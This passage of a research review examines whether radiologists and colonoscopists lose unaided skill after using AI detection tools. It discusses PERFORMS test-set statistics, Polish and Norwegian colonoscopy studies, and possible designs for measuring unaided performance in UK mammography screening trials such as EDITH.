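| Ten readers, one set | 350 | ±4 points |
| 700 readers, one set | 24,500 | ±0.4 points |

Groups are therefore much easier to measure than individuals. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, Chen (2016) reports that 59 new British readers found 72% of the cancers in a PERFORMS set, while 726 experienced readers found 86%. Detecting a gap that large does not require a long series of tests.

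The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, however, because all 700 people read the same 35 cancers. If the next set contains harder cancers, everyone's score falls, and adding more readers doesn't correct for that. Suppose the share of readers who find a given cancer varies from one cancer to another with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average score on a set of 35 would then have a margin of error of almost 7 points from the choice of cancers alone, so a national fall of five points between two sets might reflect only the difference in cancers.

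The ten British sets suggest this is a practical problem. About 700 people read each set, yet their average AUC varied between sets with a standard deviation of 0.029. Averaging over so many readers should remove nearly all the luck in individual readings, so most of that variation must come from the cases or from real changes in the workforce. The scores alone do not distinguish between these two causes.

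Organisers could repeat some old cases in each new set, although readers might remember them. They could also give half of the readers set A before they start using AI and set B afterwards, and reverse the order for the other half. The simplest solution is to compare AI users with non-users on the same set, since a hard set should lower both groups' scores.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

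Sánchez searched for studies up to August 2026 and found only one with direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance had declined after they used AI. That study was about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the live video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. They averaged almost 28 years' experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

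In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, about 39 fewer patients than at the earlier rate. Whether the AI was on depended on the examination date, so the doctors could not save it for difficult patients.

The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods without a group of doctors who never used AI. Patients in the second period were somewhat younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). But the records omitted the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, so the adjustment could not remove every difference between the patients. Three months is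 also too short to distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary drop in effort on days without AI.

A later Norwegian trial did not confirm the decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

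| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 months of further practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after AI.

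The two studies may not conflict, because the Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, while the Polish one includes adenomas of any size. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or look more abnormal, stayed the same. If doctors mainly became worse at spotting tiny growths, the decline would appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian trial, and it would matter less to patients.

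Sánchez's search included readers in screening programmes but found nothing similar for mammography. No one appears to have published measurements of how well the same mammogram readers performed without AI both before and after they began using it.

### Designs that could measure unaided screening performance

Britain is well placed to do such a study because its readers already have baseline scores, they all take the same PERFORMS sets, and AI is reaching the centres in the EDITH trial before the others. Suppose 300 readers start using AI and 400 do not, and each reader takes one set before the change and one after, both without AI. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups' changes in score would be about 1.3 points, so a five-point loss among AI users would be obvious. The scheme would need to record when each reader began using AI and how often they read with it.

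Other changes in training could complicate the comparison. In 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to reduce false recalls, and the 317 readers whom Chen's team followed had a significantly lower recall rate in the next round. If only some centres ran a similar exercise, its effect could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Test sets may also improve the skill they measure. In a 2023 thesis, *The Effect of Test-Set Training on Mammography Screen-Reading Performance*, Qenam reports that BREAST participants improved more at detecting cancer at work than colleagues who took no test sets. The participants may have been more motivated to begin with, but regular testing could plausibly hide some loss of skill, or even prevent it.

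Some of that improvement may be a change in the threshold for recall. In the 2024 study of 41 participants, those whose detection rates later rose had a median sensitivity of 92.5% and specificity of 66.5% on the test, compared with 85% and 83% for the others. The readers who improved were more willing to recall women but no better at telling cancer from normal. Their d′, calculated from these figures, was about 1.9, compared with 2.0 for the others. Any study of deskilling should therefore report both sensitivity and specificity.

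Test sets also differ from routine screening in ways that better statistics cannot correct. About half of the cases in recent PERFORMS sets show cancer, and readers know they are being tested. A stable score would show that a reader can still find cancers unaided, but not that they look carefully enough during routine screening.

Adding known cancers to routine work, as researchers did in the Boston clinic, would come closer to measuring everyday vigilance. Staff would have to hide the software's output for the whole list, because a single case without a score would stand out. Ten readers who each do 5,000 readings a year could be given 200 planted cancers between them, about one in every 250 readings, which would give a margin of error of five percentage points for the group. Staff would also have to remove the planted cases before the programme sent out any results.

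Screening services could instead schedule regular sessions without AI, much as the Polish centres had days with the AI switched off. A reader who did a tenth of their 5,000 annual readings this way would see only three or four cancers a year without AI. Across 300 readers, the sessions would include about 1,050 cancers a year, enough to measure pooled sensitivity to within about two percentage points once the interval cancers were known. Recall rates would be available much sooner.

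Women screened in AI-free sessions would lose any benefit of AI. Services could reduce this loss by running the software after the reader had recorded a decision. But readers who know the software will check their work may search less carefully, as the non-experts did in the safety-net experiment, so the recorded decision might understate what they can do alone. Sánchez also proposes audits of unassisted competence but presents them as an idea that still needs testing.

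Control groups in trials such as MASAI and EDITH can provide similar evidence, because their readers also use AI in other sessions.

Suppose that EDITH's control arm has 220,000 women, 7 in every 1,000 have cancer, and the first reader finds 85% of the cancers. Comparing the number of cancers found in the first and second halves of the trial would detect a fall in sensitivity only if it were about nine percentage points or more. Once researchers know about the interval cancers, they can calculate sensitivity directly and detect a fall of about four points. They should use the first reader's own decisions, not the result of double reading. They would also need results from centres outside the trial to tell whether any fall was due to AI or was happening everywhere.

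EDITH could also test whether readers take less care when they expect help. In one of the AI arms that ISRCTN lists, a person reads the mammogram before the AI does, so both that arm and the control arm include decisions that readers make without seeing AI output. If readers know which arm they are working in, comparing their first decisions in the two arms would show whether they find fewer cancers when the second reader is an AI instead of a colleague.
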